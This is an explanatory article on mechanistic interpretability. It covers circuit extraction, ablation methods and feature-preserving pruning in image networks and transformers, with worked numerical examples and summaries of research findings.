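# Circuit extraction and feature-preserving pruning in transformer networks

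## What are features, circuits and pruning?

Circuit extraction means finding a small part of a trained neural network, called a circuit, that is enough by itself to compute one internal quantity or perform one task. One way to find a circuit is pruning, which means removing the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or larger parts of the network that the quantity or task doesn't need. Engineers first developed pruning to make networks smaller. Using it to find circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Much of the field now studies transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

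### Features

A network processes an input x in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation vector h(x). A feature is a single quantity computed along the way. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, a study of image networks, define it in general as the projection of h(x) onto a fixed direction v:

f(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose h(x) = (2, −1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Then f(x) = 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. If v is (0, 1, 0) instead, f(x) is the second entry of h(x), −1. The activation of a single neuron is one entry of h(x), so it is a special case of the same formula.

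Under this definition, f can be a feature even if no one can name it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define features more strictly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. A feature must track a concept, and changing the feature must change the behaviour that goes with that concept. They also treat the claim that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. The looser definition is enough for pruning, because any direction gives a number for every input, and one can check whether pruning preserves that number.

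Single neurons would be the most convenient features, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring points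 are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour, which does little harm if the neighbours are rarely active at the same moment. In large language models superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues note, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Whatever the cause, a circuit that preserves a polysemantic neuron must include the machinery for all the unrelated things it responds to.

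### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. These embeddings start the residual stream, a running sum for each token that every later component reads from and adds to. The two kinds of component are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately using a wide layer of neurons.

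Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads in a layer work independently and that each adds its own output to the stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after layer L is therefore a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + (outputs of all heads in layers 1 to L) + (outputs of all MLPs in layers 1 to L)

Here h_0 stands for the embeddings. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. According to the same work, rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, would not change the model's behaviour. So no single coordinate of the residual stream is special, and a feature there has to be a direction. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so there is a stronger case for treating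 single neurons as features.

Because the stream is a sum, the model can be drawn as a graph with its components as nodes. Each component reads the total of what earlier components wrote, and each contribution to that total can be treated as a separate edge. Researchers have done most of their circuit work on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters. It has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The final logits therefore have 157 incoming edges, one from each head and MLP and one from the embeddings. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) splits every head further by its three inputs: the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the values, which determine what it copies. The resulting graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges. Other researchers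 use a separate node for each head at each token position, or go down to single neurons. Researchers choose how fine to make the graph, so the same model can yield quite different-looking circuits.

A circuit is a subset of the graph said to compute a given feature or perform a given task. A mask specifies that subset, with a 1 for each weight, node or edge to keep and a 0 for each one to remove. A graph with 32,923 edges has 2^32,923 possible edge masks, which is too many to test, and methods for finding circuits differ mostly in how they avoid testing every mask.

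Papers report circuit sizes as "sparsity" but use the word in opposite senses. For Hamblin and colleagues, a circuit of sparsity 0.1 keeps 10 percent of the relevant parts. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), a sparsity of 99.96 percent means that 0.04 percent of the edges remain. Reporting the share kept, which is the fraction of weights, nodes or edges left after pruning, avoids the confusion.

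### Two reasons to prune

Pruning for size goes back to work by Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla in 1989. The aim is a model that takes less memory or runs faster and is still about as good at everything it did before. Engineers remove either individual weights (unstructured pruning) or whole groups such as heads and layers (structured pruning), which lowers accuracy, and then usually retrain what is left. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) does this with Qwen models specialised for mathematics and for code, and retraining recovers much of the lost accuracy. In some cases a moderately pruned model scores higher than a lightly pruned one after retraining. The final score therefore depends on both what the remaining weights retained after pruning and what they could learn in retraining.

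Retraining a pruned network is unsuitable when the goal is to understand the original model, because the retrained network may do the task in a way the original never did. Hamblin and colleagues therefore forbid retraining and require every weight to either keep its exact original value or become zero. Any computation the pruned network performs was then already present in the full one.

Circuit extraction differs from compression in that it leaves the surviving weights unchanged. Both can skip retraining. *Olica* (He and Lin, 2025), for example, is a compression method that avoids retraining to save resources. But it also compresses the products of weight matrices and adds small correction matrices to make up for pruning errors, so the result is a modified model rather than a circuit of the original.

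Compression and circuit extraction also differ in what they preserve and what they cut. Compression tries to preserve general performance, while circuit extraction preserves one feature or task, even if the model's other abilities are lost. Whole heads and layers are natural things to cut for speed, but Bhaskar and colleagues find them too coarse for explaining a computation. They cut edges instead, which does not by itself make the model smaller or faster.

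Even with the weights unchanged, there are so many possible masks that a search might find a subset of the model that happens to do the task, although the full model does it another way. To check for this, Conmy and colleagues run their search methods on networks with shuffled weights, where there should be no circuit to find.

### What takes the place of a removed part

To remove part of a transformer, such as an attention head, researchers replace its output with something else, because later components still read the residual stream. This is called ablation, and it has three common forms. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over a set of reference inputs. Interchange ablation, which some papers call resampling, patching or counterfactual ablation, uses the part's output on an altered input, usually a prompt with the same wording but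 a different right answer.

To see the difference, suppose the score for the right answer is the sum of the contributions from one head and from the rest of the model. On the original prompt, the head contributes 7 and the rest of the model contributes 3. The head contributes 5 on average over the reference prompts, and 4 on the altered prompt.

| Ablation | Value in the head's place | Score | Drop |
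|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Mean | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Interchange | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The head looks more than three times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains why by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from the average, here 5 + 2. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation only the deviation. (In a real model the later components also recompute their outputs from the changed stream, so effects do not add up this neatly.)

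The right choice depends on what the 5 was doing. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Removing that constant can then disrupt computation unrelated to the task. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the head may never produce that average value on any prompt. Interchange ablation uses a value the head does produce, but it requires a well-chosen altered prompt for every original one. The choice can change the conclusion. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which kept only the identified components and replaced everything else, the model made the same prediction as before in 33 percent of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3 percent when they were values from another input.

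Ablation also gives a mask its exact meaning. If z is the mask value of the edge from node j to node i, then node i receives

z × (j's normal output) + (1 − z) × (j's replacement output)

Node i receives node j's normal output when z = 1 and the replacement when z = 0. Either way, every other node that reads from j still gets the normal output. Running a circuit means running the model with z = 1 on the circuit's edges and z = 0 on all the others.

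### The standard test tasks

Researchers compare circuit methods on a few simple tasks in which the next token is easy to score. They use four of these tasks repeatedly.

| Task | Example prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | After Mary and John arrived at the park, John handed the ball to | Mary |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any of 33 to 99 |
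| Gendered pronoun | So Dave is a really great friend, isn't | he |
| Docstring | A Python function with arguments path, mode, width, height, depth, label, then a description with entries for width and height and an empty third entry | depth |

Wang and colleagues introduced IOI. The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and prefers the right name 99.3 percent of the time. The researchers traced this by hand to 26 attention heads that together find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. For their ablations, they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that one name is repeated, which the model needs to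 solve the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI because the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways and earlier findings are available for comparison.

The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The score is the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones, and GPT-2 small scores 81.7 percent. The altered prompt replaces the last two digits of the start year with 01, so if the start year ends in 32, a component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 instead raises that of years after 01. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit consisting of a few heads that attend to the start year and the last four MLPs, which raise the probability of later years. The task usefully complements IOI, where the known circuit is all attention heads.

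Chris Mathwin and colleagues devised the gendered pronoun task, also for GPT-2 small. The altered prompt replaces the name with "That person". Conmy and colleagues find that MLPs matter more in this task than in IOI.

The docstring task, from Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, uses a different model, a four-layer transformer without MLPs trained on English and Python. A docstring is the text inside a function that describes its arguments, normally in the order the function lists them, so the model can use that order to predict the next name. The hand-drawn circuit has 37 of the graph's 1,377 edges.

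Conmy and colleagues score automatic methods by how well they recover such hand-found circuits, so the quality of those circuits matters. When they rebuilt the circuits edge by edge and ablated everything else, the IOI circuit reached a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. The greater-than circuit reached 72 percent, compared with 84 for the full model. The docstring circuit scored −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it preferred a wrong name. Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed that circuit's edges but lacked the software to test them. The automatic search also found a head that was missing from their main circuit and that they had later added to improve its performance.

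## How does pruning extract the circuit of one feature in an image network?

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez developed feature-preserving pruning on convolutional networks, a type of image model. Engineers already had scores for deciding which weights they could remove from a network without causing many more mistakes. Hamblin and colleagues used the same scores to preserve the value of one feature instead of the accuracy of the whole network.

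### What the method removes and what it preserves

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of two-dimensional grids, or channels, and produces a new stack. For a colour photograph, the first three channels hold the red, green and blue values. Each filter in the layer produces one output channel, and it has a separate kernel (a small grid of weights) for every input channel. Each kernel slides across its channel and produces a map. The filter then adds up the maps and a constant, its bias:

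output channel = (kernel 1 ∗ channel 1) + … + (kernel n ∗ channel n) + bias

The symbol ∗ means convolution, the sliding operation. The ReLU function then usually replaces negative values with zero. Each kernel links one channel to another, so the network can be drawn as a graph with filters as nodes and kernels as edges. Hamblin and colleagues prune kernels because a circuit with few edges makes a readable diagram.

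Let θ be the original weights, θ′ the weights after pruning and x_1 to x_n a chosen set of images. The aim is to find the θ′ that minimises

|f(x_1; θ) − f(x_1; θ′)| + … + |f(x_n; θ) − f(x_n; θ′)|

while keeping at most k kernels, without any retraining. The result depends on the images, because the circuit only has to preserve f on those.

A single filter in the third layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 12,864 kernels before it, far too many to test every mask. The method therefore gives each kernel a saliency score, an estimate of how much f would change without it, and keeps the k kernels with the highest scores.

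### Scoring the kernels

The direct way to measure a weight's importance is to remove it and run the network again, but that takes a separate run for each of what may be millions of weights. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, found a cheaper estimate. They multiply each weight w by its mask value c and calculate how fast the loss L, the measure of error that training reduces, changes as c moves away from 1:

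∂L/∂c = w × ∂L/∂w

One forward and one backward pass give this value for every weight at once. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) had already derived a similar estimate for activations in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. If the loss changes roughly linearly as an activation a falls to zero, removing that activation changes the loss by about |a × ∂L/∂a|.

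The key step in feature-preserving pruning is to replace L with f in these formulas. A kernel that helps the network recognise boats affects the loss, but a filter that detects dog faces may not use it. The replacement also avoids a difficulty with trained networks, because training pushes the gradient of the loss towards zero, as Molchanov and colleagues note, but does not do this to the gradient of an individual feature.

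For one image, the scores of a kernel are:

- **ActGrad:** (1/HW) Σ |a × ∂f/∂a|, summed over the H × W positions of the map that the kernel produces.
- **SNIP:** (1/K_hK_w) Σ |w × ∂f/∂w|, summed over the K_h × K_w weights in the kernel.
- **Magnitude:** (1/K_hK_w) Σ |w|, a baseline that ignores the images. Kernels with no path to the feature score zero.

Hamblin and colleagues add up the scores from each image in a set. Their ActGrad score differs slightly from the original by Molchanov and colleagues, who take the absolute value after averaging over the map rather than before. If a kernel contributes +3 at one position and −3 at another, the original score is 0 and the ActGrad score is 3.

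A small example shows why the gradient matters. Suppose f = 2·x1 + 0.1·x2, with x1 = 0.01 and x2 = 5. The gradient of f with respect to each weight is that weight's input, so the SNIP score is the weight times the input. The first weight scores 0.02 and the second scores 0.5, even though the first weight is 20 times larger.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 0.1 |
| Input | 0.01 | 5 |
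| Magnitude score | 2 | 0.1 |
| SNIP score | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Value of f with this weight alone | 0.02 | 0.5 |

If only one weight can be kept, magnitude pruning keeps the first and loses nearly all of f, while SNIP keeps the second, which contributes 0.5 of f's total of 0.52.

The scores are exact here because f is a plain sum, but ReLU makes them less reliable. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(p − q) with p = 2 and q = 3. Its output is 0, and a small change in p or q leaves it at 0, so both get a score of zero from this unit, even though removing q would raise the output to 2. Using many images helps, since the unit will probably be active on some of them.

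Another weakness is that each score estimates the effect of removing one kernel from an otherwise intact network, when pruning may remove thousands. A kernel can score highly because of the input it gets from an earlier kernel, and become useless once that earlier kernel is gone. FORCE, a method from de Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Skeletonization*, deals with this by pruning in rounds and recomputing the SNIP scores after each one. With m kernels at the start and k at the end, the number left after round t of T is

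k_t = m × (k/m)^(t/T)

Cutting 12,864 kernels to 13 in ten rounds would mean keeping about half of the remaining kernels in each round. A kernel that FORCE sets to zero in an early round can return later if its new score is high enough.

Hamblin and colleagues use ten rounds of FORCE, but they point out that its goal differs from theirs. De Jorge and colleagues wanted a pruned network that would train well, so they looked for weights with a strong influence on the loss, whereas feature-preserving pruning needs f to stay the same. Each round of FORCE estimates the change from the previous pruned network rather than the original, so errors can build up.

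### How small the circuits get

Hamblin and colleagues tested the scores on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also tested a second AlexNet, which they had trained further with a penalty that pushes whole kernels and filters towards zero. The penalty lowered the network's accuracy from 56.55 to 53.03 percent.

In each network they chose 60 filters at random, from the third convolutional layer onwards, and computed scores on 2,000 images, two per category. They then pruned each filter's circuit to 13 sizes, from 99 percent down to 0.1 percent of the kernels that feed into the filter. They measured preservation as the absolute Pearson correlation between the filter's original activations and those the pruned circuit produces. A value of 1 means one set of activations can be recovered from the other by rescaling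 and shifting, even if the values differ.

ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE performed about equally well, though ActGrad did slightly better at some sizes. All three beat magnitude pruning, even in the AlexNet trained to keep its weights small where possible. FORCE's extra rounds brought no clear benefit, so later experiments used ActGrad.

They next extracted circuits for all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In the version trained with the penalty, every filter kept a correlation above 0.99 when about half of its kernels remained. The filters began to differ widely when around 20 percent remained, and a few still had well-preserved activations at 0.1 percent.

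Pruning can cut every path from the image to the feature, so that the circuit cannot respond to the image. In the penalised AlexNet, this happened to 5.7 percent of circuits with 1 percent of kernels kept, 29.8 percent with 0.5 percent kept, and 80.7 percent with 0.1 percent kept. These circuits were assigned a correlation of 0.

The circuits also depend on how one compares scores between layers. With raw scores and 10 percent of kernels kept, circuits from the penalised AlexNet contained almost all the kernels in the first layer. Rescaling the scores within each layer to run from 0 to 1 reduced this to between 35 and 60 percent. It improved preservation for some features and worsened it for others. So reasonable versions of the method can find different circuits, and whether a circuit includes a particular kernel may depend on how the scores were scaled.

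A person can inspect the smallest circuits in full. For filter 56 in AlexNet's third layer, Hamblin and colleagues reduced the 12,864 preceding kernels to 13, and the filter's activations still correlated highly with the originals. They drew the whole circuit, from the pixels to the filter, with thicker lines for higher-scoring kernels. Beside each filter they placed a feature visualisation, an artificial image adjusted until it strongly activates the filter. The thickest lines suggest that filter 56 mainly detects a magenta dot, right of centre in the part of the image it covers. The visualisation made from the full network had suggested something much more complicated.

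Later work by the same group gives a reason to check such readings against real photographs. In *Feature Accentuation* (2024), Hamblin, Thomas Fel and colleagues compared the activations that different images produce inside a network. Ordinary feature visualisations produced patterns unlike those of natural images. Changing a photograph while keeping its early activations close to the original produced much more natural patterns. The visualisations in the 2022 diagrams are also artificial images, although they were made from the pruned circuit, which leaves fewer unnatural ways to produce a high activation.

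### Splitting one filter into several circuits

Because the scores depend on the images, one can also prune for a filter's response to a particular kind of image. Hamblin and colleagues used this to study polysemantic filters, such as one that responds to both cats and cars. The filter might detect something cats and cars share that people fail to notice, in which case the same kernels should account for both responses. Or the network might detect cats and cars separately and combine the results in one filter, in which case pruning should be able to separate the two detectors.

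To find candidates, they took the 300 image patches that activated each filter most and looked at how all the filters in that layer responded to them. If the responses fell into distinct groups, the layer distinguished between kinds of patch that all strongly activated the single filter. One such filter, filter 9 in the fifth layer of the penalised AlexNet, responded to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

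They pruned once with the terrier patches and once with the metal ones, at 70 sizes from 50 percent to 0.5 percent of the kernels. They measured the absolute difference between the original and pruned activations, divided by the average original activation, because correlation would have been of little use when all the patches activate the filter strongly. Each circuit preserved the response to its own category at sizes where it had lost the response to the other. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels, which detect simple patterns such as edges, and diverged in later layers.

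Any two sets of images might give somewhat different circuits, so a control was run in which the terrier and metal patches were mixed and split randomly into two halves, and the network was pruned for each half. Each circuit preserved the filter's responses to both halves equally well, and the two circuits shared most of their kernels. The separation in the main experiment therefore came from the categories. The circuit of a filter that responded to monkey faces and written text separated in the same way.

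For these two filters, separate computations explain the results better than a hidden common feature does. The results do not show how many filters are like this, because the study included only filters whose strongest images already formed groups. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) found more examples in larger ResNet networks. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, Dreyer and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most, computed activation × gradient scores for the layer before, and grouped the images by those scores. One neuron's images split into lipstick and boars. Overall, the groups were more visually coherent than groups based on activations. But Dreyer and colleagues assumed that each meaning has its own circuit, and they did not prune the network to test whether the circuits work separately.

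Pruning can split a filter into separate circuits even when the filter is not polysemantic. Filter 53 in AlexNet's fourth layer seems to detect concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues tested it with drawings of quarter-circle arcs, varying the size of the circle and the angle of the arc, and pruned for one arc that activated it strongly. The resulting circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. Pruning for an arc at another angle preserved the responses to that angle instead, and the two circuits shared less than 10 percent of their kernels. The "circle detector" is thus partly a collection of arc detectors for different angles. Finding separate circuits is therefore not enough to call a filter polysemantic, because one still has to judge whether the things it responds to are related.

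The same filter gave negative activations to right-angled corners, and pruning for individual corners produced circuits that preserved this inhibition. Again, circuits for different angles could share less than 10 percent of their kernels. So the filter responds to circles but has connections that stop it from responding to squares. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, later argued that this pattern is general. They say that explaining a rabbit detector by its ear, eye and leg detectors is incomplete without the negative weights that keep it from responding to other things.

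### Later tests and remaining limits

The scores depend on a linear approximation. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) checked it in several image networks in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. They added up activation × gradient over a whole layer and compared the total with the value of a category's output unit. The two were almost perfectly correlated for most layers, but the correlation was much weaker for the pixels. This is reassuring about the total, but the individual scores could still contain errors that cancel out when added.

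The same paper shows that superposition can make these scores misleading, using tiny networks trained to output the absolute values of six inputs. With 12 hidden neurons, each output depended only on its own input, but with fewer neurons, unrelated inputs made large positive and negative contributions that mostly cancelled. ActGrad takes absolute values, so contributions of +2 and −2 would each score 2 although they add up to zero. Dropping only one of them would change the feature, so a circuit may have to include connections that only cancel interference.

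The group has since applied the method to AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one for each category. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) replaced each unit's output with that of its pruned circuit and measured how well the network still recognised the category, with a deduction for false alarms. They also adjusted one constant per circuit to correct for a general shift in its output. The circuits kept roughly half of the weights on average and scored 47.5 percent on new images, compared with 52.3 percent for the full network.

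Other versions of the procedure gave much smaller circuits. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) found in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* that circuits needed a median of only 5 percent of the connections to reach 85 percent of the original score. Pruning at first raised the score, to a median peak of 188 percent of the original with 13.3 percent of the connections left. They suggest that pruning removes pathways that compete with the category. A circuit that scores so much higher than the original unit is not reproducing the unit's values, so although it may be a good classifier, it does not preserve the feature by the 2022 objective.

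In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) prune positive and negative connections separately to keep the two in balance. Their circuits use 6 percent of the network and are 2 percent more accurate than the full network. The circuits keep about 93 percent of the weights in the first layer and 5.2 percent in the sixth. In the sixth layer, the median connection appears in 3 of the 1,000 circuits. Different categories share the early processing and separate later, as with the terriers and metal cylinders.

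It is unclear how much any of these circuits depends on the chosen images. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Circuits* that swapping a few images for others of the same thing can noticeably change a circuit. They repeat the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the parts that it selects consistently. They can then prove, with a chosen level of statistical confidence, that these parts would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples. In tests on GPT-2 small, the stable circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges than ordinary circuits and were at least as accurate, so much of an ordinary circuit can be a product of the particular examples used to find it.

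The original experiments covered a few convolutional networks and treated each filter as a feature. The formulas also work when the feature is any other direction, and they apply to pruning single weights or whole filters as well as kernels. Hamblin and colleagues left transformers to future work, and the group's three follow-up studies of category circuits all use AlexNet. Other researchers have studied image transformers. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), for example, searches for the edges that a vision transformer needs to recognise a category, using pairs of images that each consist of an original and an altered version without the object.

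## How does pruning single weights differ from pruning whole convolutional filters?

Pruning can remove single weights, kernels or whole filters, in increasing order of size. Hamblin and colleagues prune kernels. The choice of unit affects what a circuit can leave out, how easy the circuit is to read and whether it runs any faster.

### One convolutional layer

In a convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 256 filters and 3 × 3 kernels, each filter has 128 kernels, or 1,152 weights. The whole layer has 32,768 kernels and 294,912 weights, plus one bias per filter.

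| Removed | Weights lost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1 | Changes the pattern that one kernel responds to |
| One kernel | 9 | Cuts the route from one input channel to one output channel |
| One filter | 1,152 | Deletes an output channel for every later feature |

Suppose each row of a kernel is −1, 0, 1. This kernel responds to vertical edges that are darker on the left. On a patch of uniform brightness 5 it outputs 0, because the negative and positive weights cancel. If one of the −1s is pruned, it outputs 5 on the same patch, so it now responds to uniform brightness as well. The kernel still connects the same two channels, but it passes on different information.

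Removing a whole kernel stops one filter from using an input channel, but the other 255 filters still use it. Removing a whole filter also eliminates its output channel, which affects the next layer. If that layer also has 256 filters with 3 × 3 kernels, 256 of its kernels, with 2,304 weights, no longer receive any input.

Removing all of a filter's kernels does not fully remove the filter, because it still outputs its bias. Hamblin and colleagues delete such biases when they draw a circuit. Deleting them made a difference only when less than about 10 percent of the kernels remained, and usually a small one. They also find dead ends, which are kernels left with no path from the image or no path to the feature. Deleting these does not change the result, so a circuit may be smaller than its nominal size.

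Pruning single weights, kernels or filters can leave very different structures, even when the same share of weights remains. Keeping one ninth of this layer's weights could leave one weight in every kernel, about 3,640 whole kernels, or 28 whole filters. In the first case, all 32,768 routes survive, so a diagram of the pruned network would have as many edges as a diagram of the original.

Filters are made of kernels, and kernels are made of weights, so the best mask over single weights is at least as good as the best mask of the same size over kernels or filters. It is also harder to find, because the layer has 2^256 filter masks but 2^294,912 weight masks. In practice, the extra freedom helps a great deal. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) cites results showing that 90 percent of the single weights in the image network ResNet50 can easily be removed without losing accuracy, while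 removing more than half of the columns of its weight matrices is difficult even with extensive retraining.

### The same units in a transformer

A linear layer in a transformer does the same calculation at every token:

output i = W_i1 × input 1 + … + W_in × input n + bias i

A linear layer in a transformer is equivalent to a convolution with 1 × 1 kernels, because convolving with a single number is multiplication. Each kernel is one weight, W_ij, and each filter is the row of weights that produces one output. Pruning a single weight in a transformer therefore corresponds to pruning a whole kernel in an image network, since a 1 × 1 kernel has no spatial pattern to alter.

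GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token in its residual stream, attention heads of width 64 and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Oskin (2026) trains models with these dimensions in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*. Each head has query, key, value and output matrices, each with 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights. Each MLP neuron reads from the stream through 768 weights and writes to it through another 768.

| Removed | Weights lost, without biases or embeddings |
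|---|---|
| Single weight | 1 |
| MLP neuron | 1,536 |
| Coordinate of the residual stream | 110,592 |
| Attention head | 196,608 |
| MLP layer | 4,718,592 |
| Edge between two components | 0 |

The neuron is the closest counterpart of a filter in a transformer. It produces one number per token, which later components can use only through the neuron's write vector. As with filters, deleting only the read vector leaves a constant output that depends on the neuron's bias and still enters the residual stream. A coordinate of the residual stream looks more like a channel, but all 144 heads and all 12 MLPs can add to it, rather than a single filter producing it, and removing it affects every one of them.

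In a transformer, edges between components have no weights of their own. Suppose an MLP reads the sum of two heads' outputs, a + b. Its read matrix W computes W(a + b) = Wa + Wb. Setting a weight in W to zero changes both terms, so zeroing weights generally can't remove head a's contribution without also changing head b's. Cutting the edge from head a requires calculating the two contributions separately and replacing only Wa. In an image network without skip connections, an edge can be cut by deleting a kernel.

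### Where the comparison fails

Attention has no counterpart in a convolution. A 3 × 3 kernel stores a weight for the pixel one step to the left, and that weight is the same for every image. An attention head calculates how much one token reads from another each time it runs. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, writes the score between tokens i and j, up to a scaling factor, as

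x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j

where x_i and x_j are the vectors at the two tokens, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. The softmax function then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100.

No stored weight connects "Mary" to the last word of an IOI prompt. Deleting a single query weight changes the attention head's scores on every text. Deleting all the query weights and biases sets every score to 0, but the head stays active and draws equally on each token. If two tokens had scores of 2 and 0, the head would take 88 percent of its information from the first before the deletion and 50 percent from each afterward. Silencing the head requires removing its value or output weights. The link between two particular tokens can only be cut by intervening in the attention calculation itself.

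Normalisation also differs. Before a component reads the residual stream, a transformer rescales the whole vector according to its overall size, so removing one coordinate changes the others. RMSNorm, the simplest version, turns (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8), up to a constant factor. If pruning sets the 6 to zero, (0, 8) becomes (0, 1), so the second number rises from 0.8 to 1. The change is usually small with 768 coordinates, but some coordinates are unusually large. If 767 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 20, removing the large one makes the others 23 percent larger after rescaling. Many image networks instead normalise with averages stored during training, so removing one channel doesn't rescale the others.

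### Which axes?

The freedom to rotate the residual stream causes more trouble for weight pruning. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that it holds exactly for models with RMSNorm. Let Q be a rotation matrix. Multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by Q, and every matrix that reads from it by Q^T, which undoes the rotation. Where a component used to compute xW, it now computes

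(xQ)(Q^T W) = xW

RMSNorm doesn't interfere, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The rotation has to be the same everywhere, as *ARO* (2026) points out, because the embeddings, all layers and the final output matrix share one stream.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from other directions, so LayerNorm does not allow arbitrary rotations, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move the subtraction and the learned scales into neighbouring matrices. The resulting model uses RMSNorm, computes the same function as before, and can be rotated freely.

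A two-dimensional example shows how rotation affects pruning. Suppose a neuron has read weights (1, 0) and the stream is (3, 4), so the neuron receives 3. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives the following.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Read weights | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Stream | (3, 4) | (−0.71, 4.95) |
| Neuron's input | 3 | 3 |
| Input without the first weight | 0 | 3.5 |
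| Input without the second weight | 3 | −0.5 |

In the original axes, one of the two weights is already zero, so removing it changes nothing, but in the rotated axes removing either weight changes the result. Because pruning must either keep each weight's value or set it to zero, the two versions allow different circuits even though the full models behave identically.

Gradient scores have the same problem. If the feature is the neuron's input, the weight-times-gradient contributions are 3 and 0 in the original axes, and −0.5 and 3.5 in the rotated ones. Both pairs add up to 3, but SNIP takes absolute values, which add up to 3 in the original axes and 4 in the rotated ones.

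Rotating the residual stream does not change which heads, MLP neurons or edges between components a circuit contains, because the components' outputs rotate with it. MLP neurons also have fixed axes of their own, but the axes inside a head are less fixed. Singh points out that rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves every attention score unchanged, so the head's 64 query coordinates depend on a choice of axes.

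Compression methods use this freedom. SliceGPT picks axes in which some coordinates carry little of the signal, then deletes those coordinates. In the original axes, this amounts to removing directions from the stream. Ashkboos and colleagues used it to remove up to 25 percent of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B, a language model from Meta, while keeping 99 percent of its performance on standard tasks. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make weight matrices easier to compress. Both methods benefit from rotation only because some axes are better for compression than others.

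### Training favours some axes

Training does not treat all axes alike, even though the function allows any of them. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached unusually large values. Such outliers should be rare if features pointed in random directions, because each feature would spread over many coordinates.

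Replacing LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes did not remove the outliers. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not need its original axes to work. A model trained with a different random rotation for every read and write performed as well as the ordinary model but had almost no outliers.

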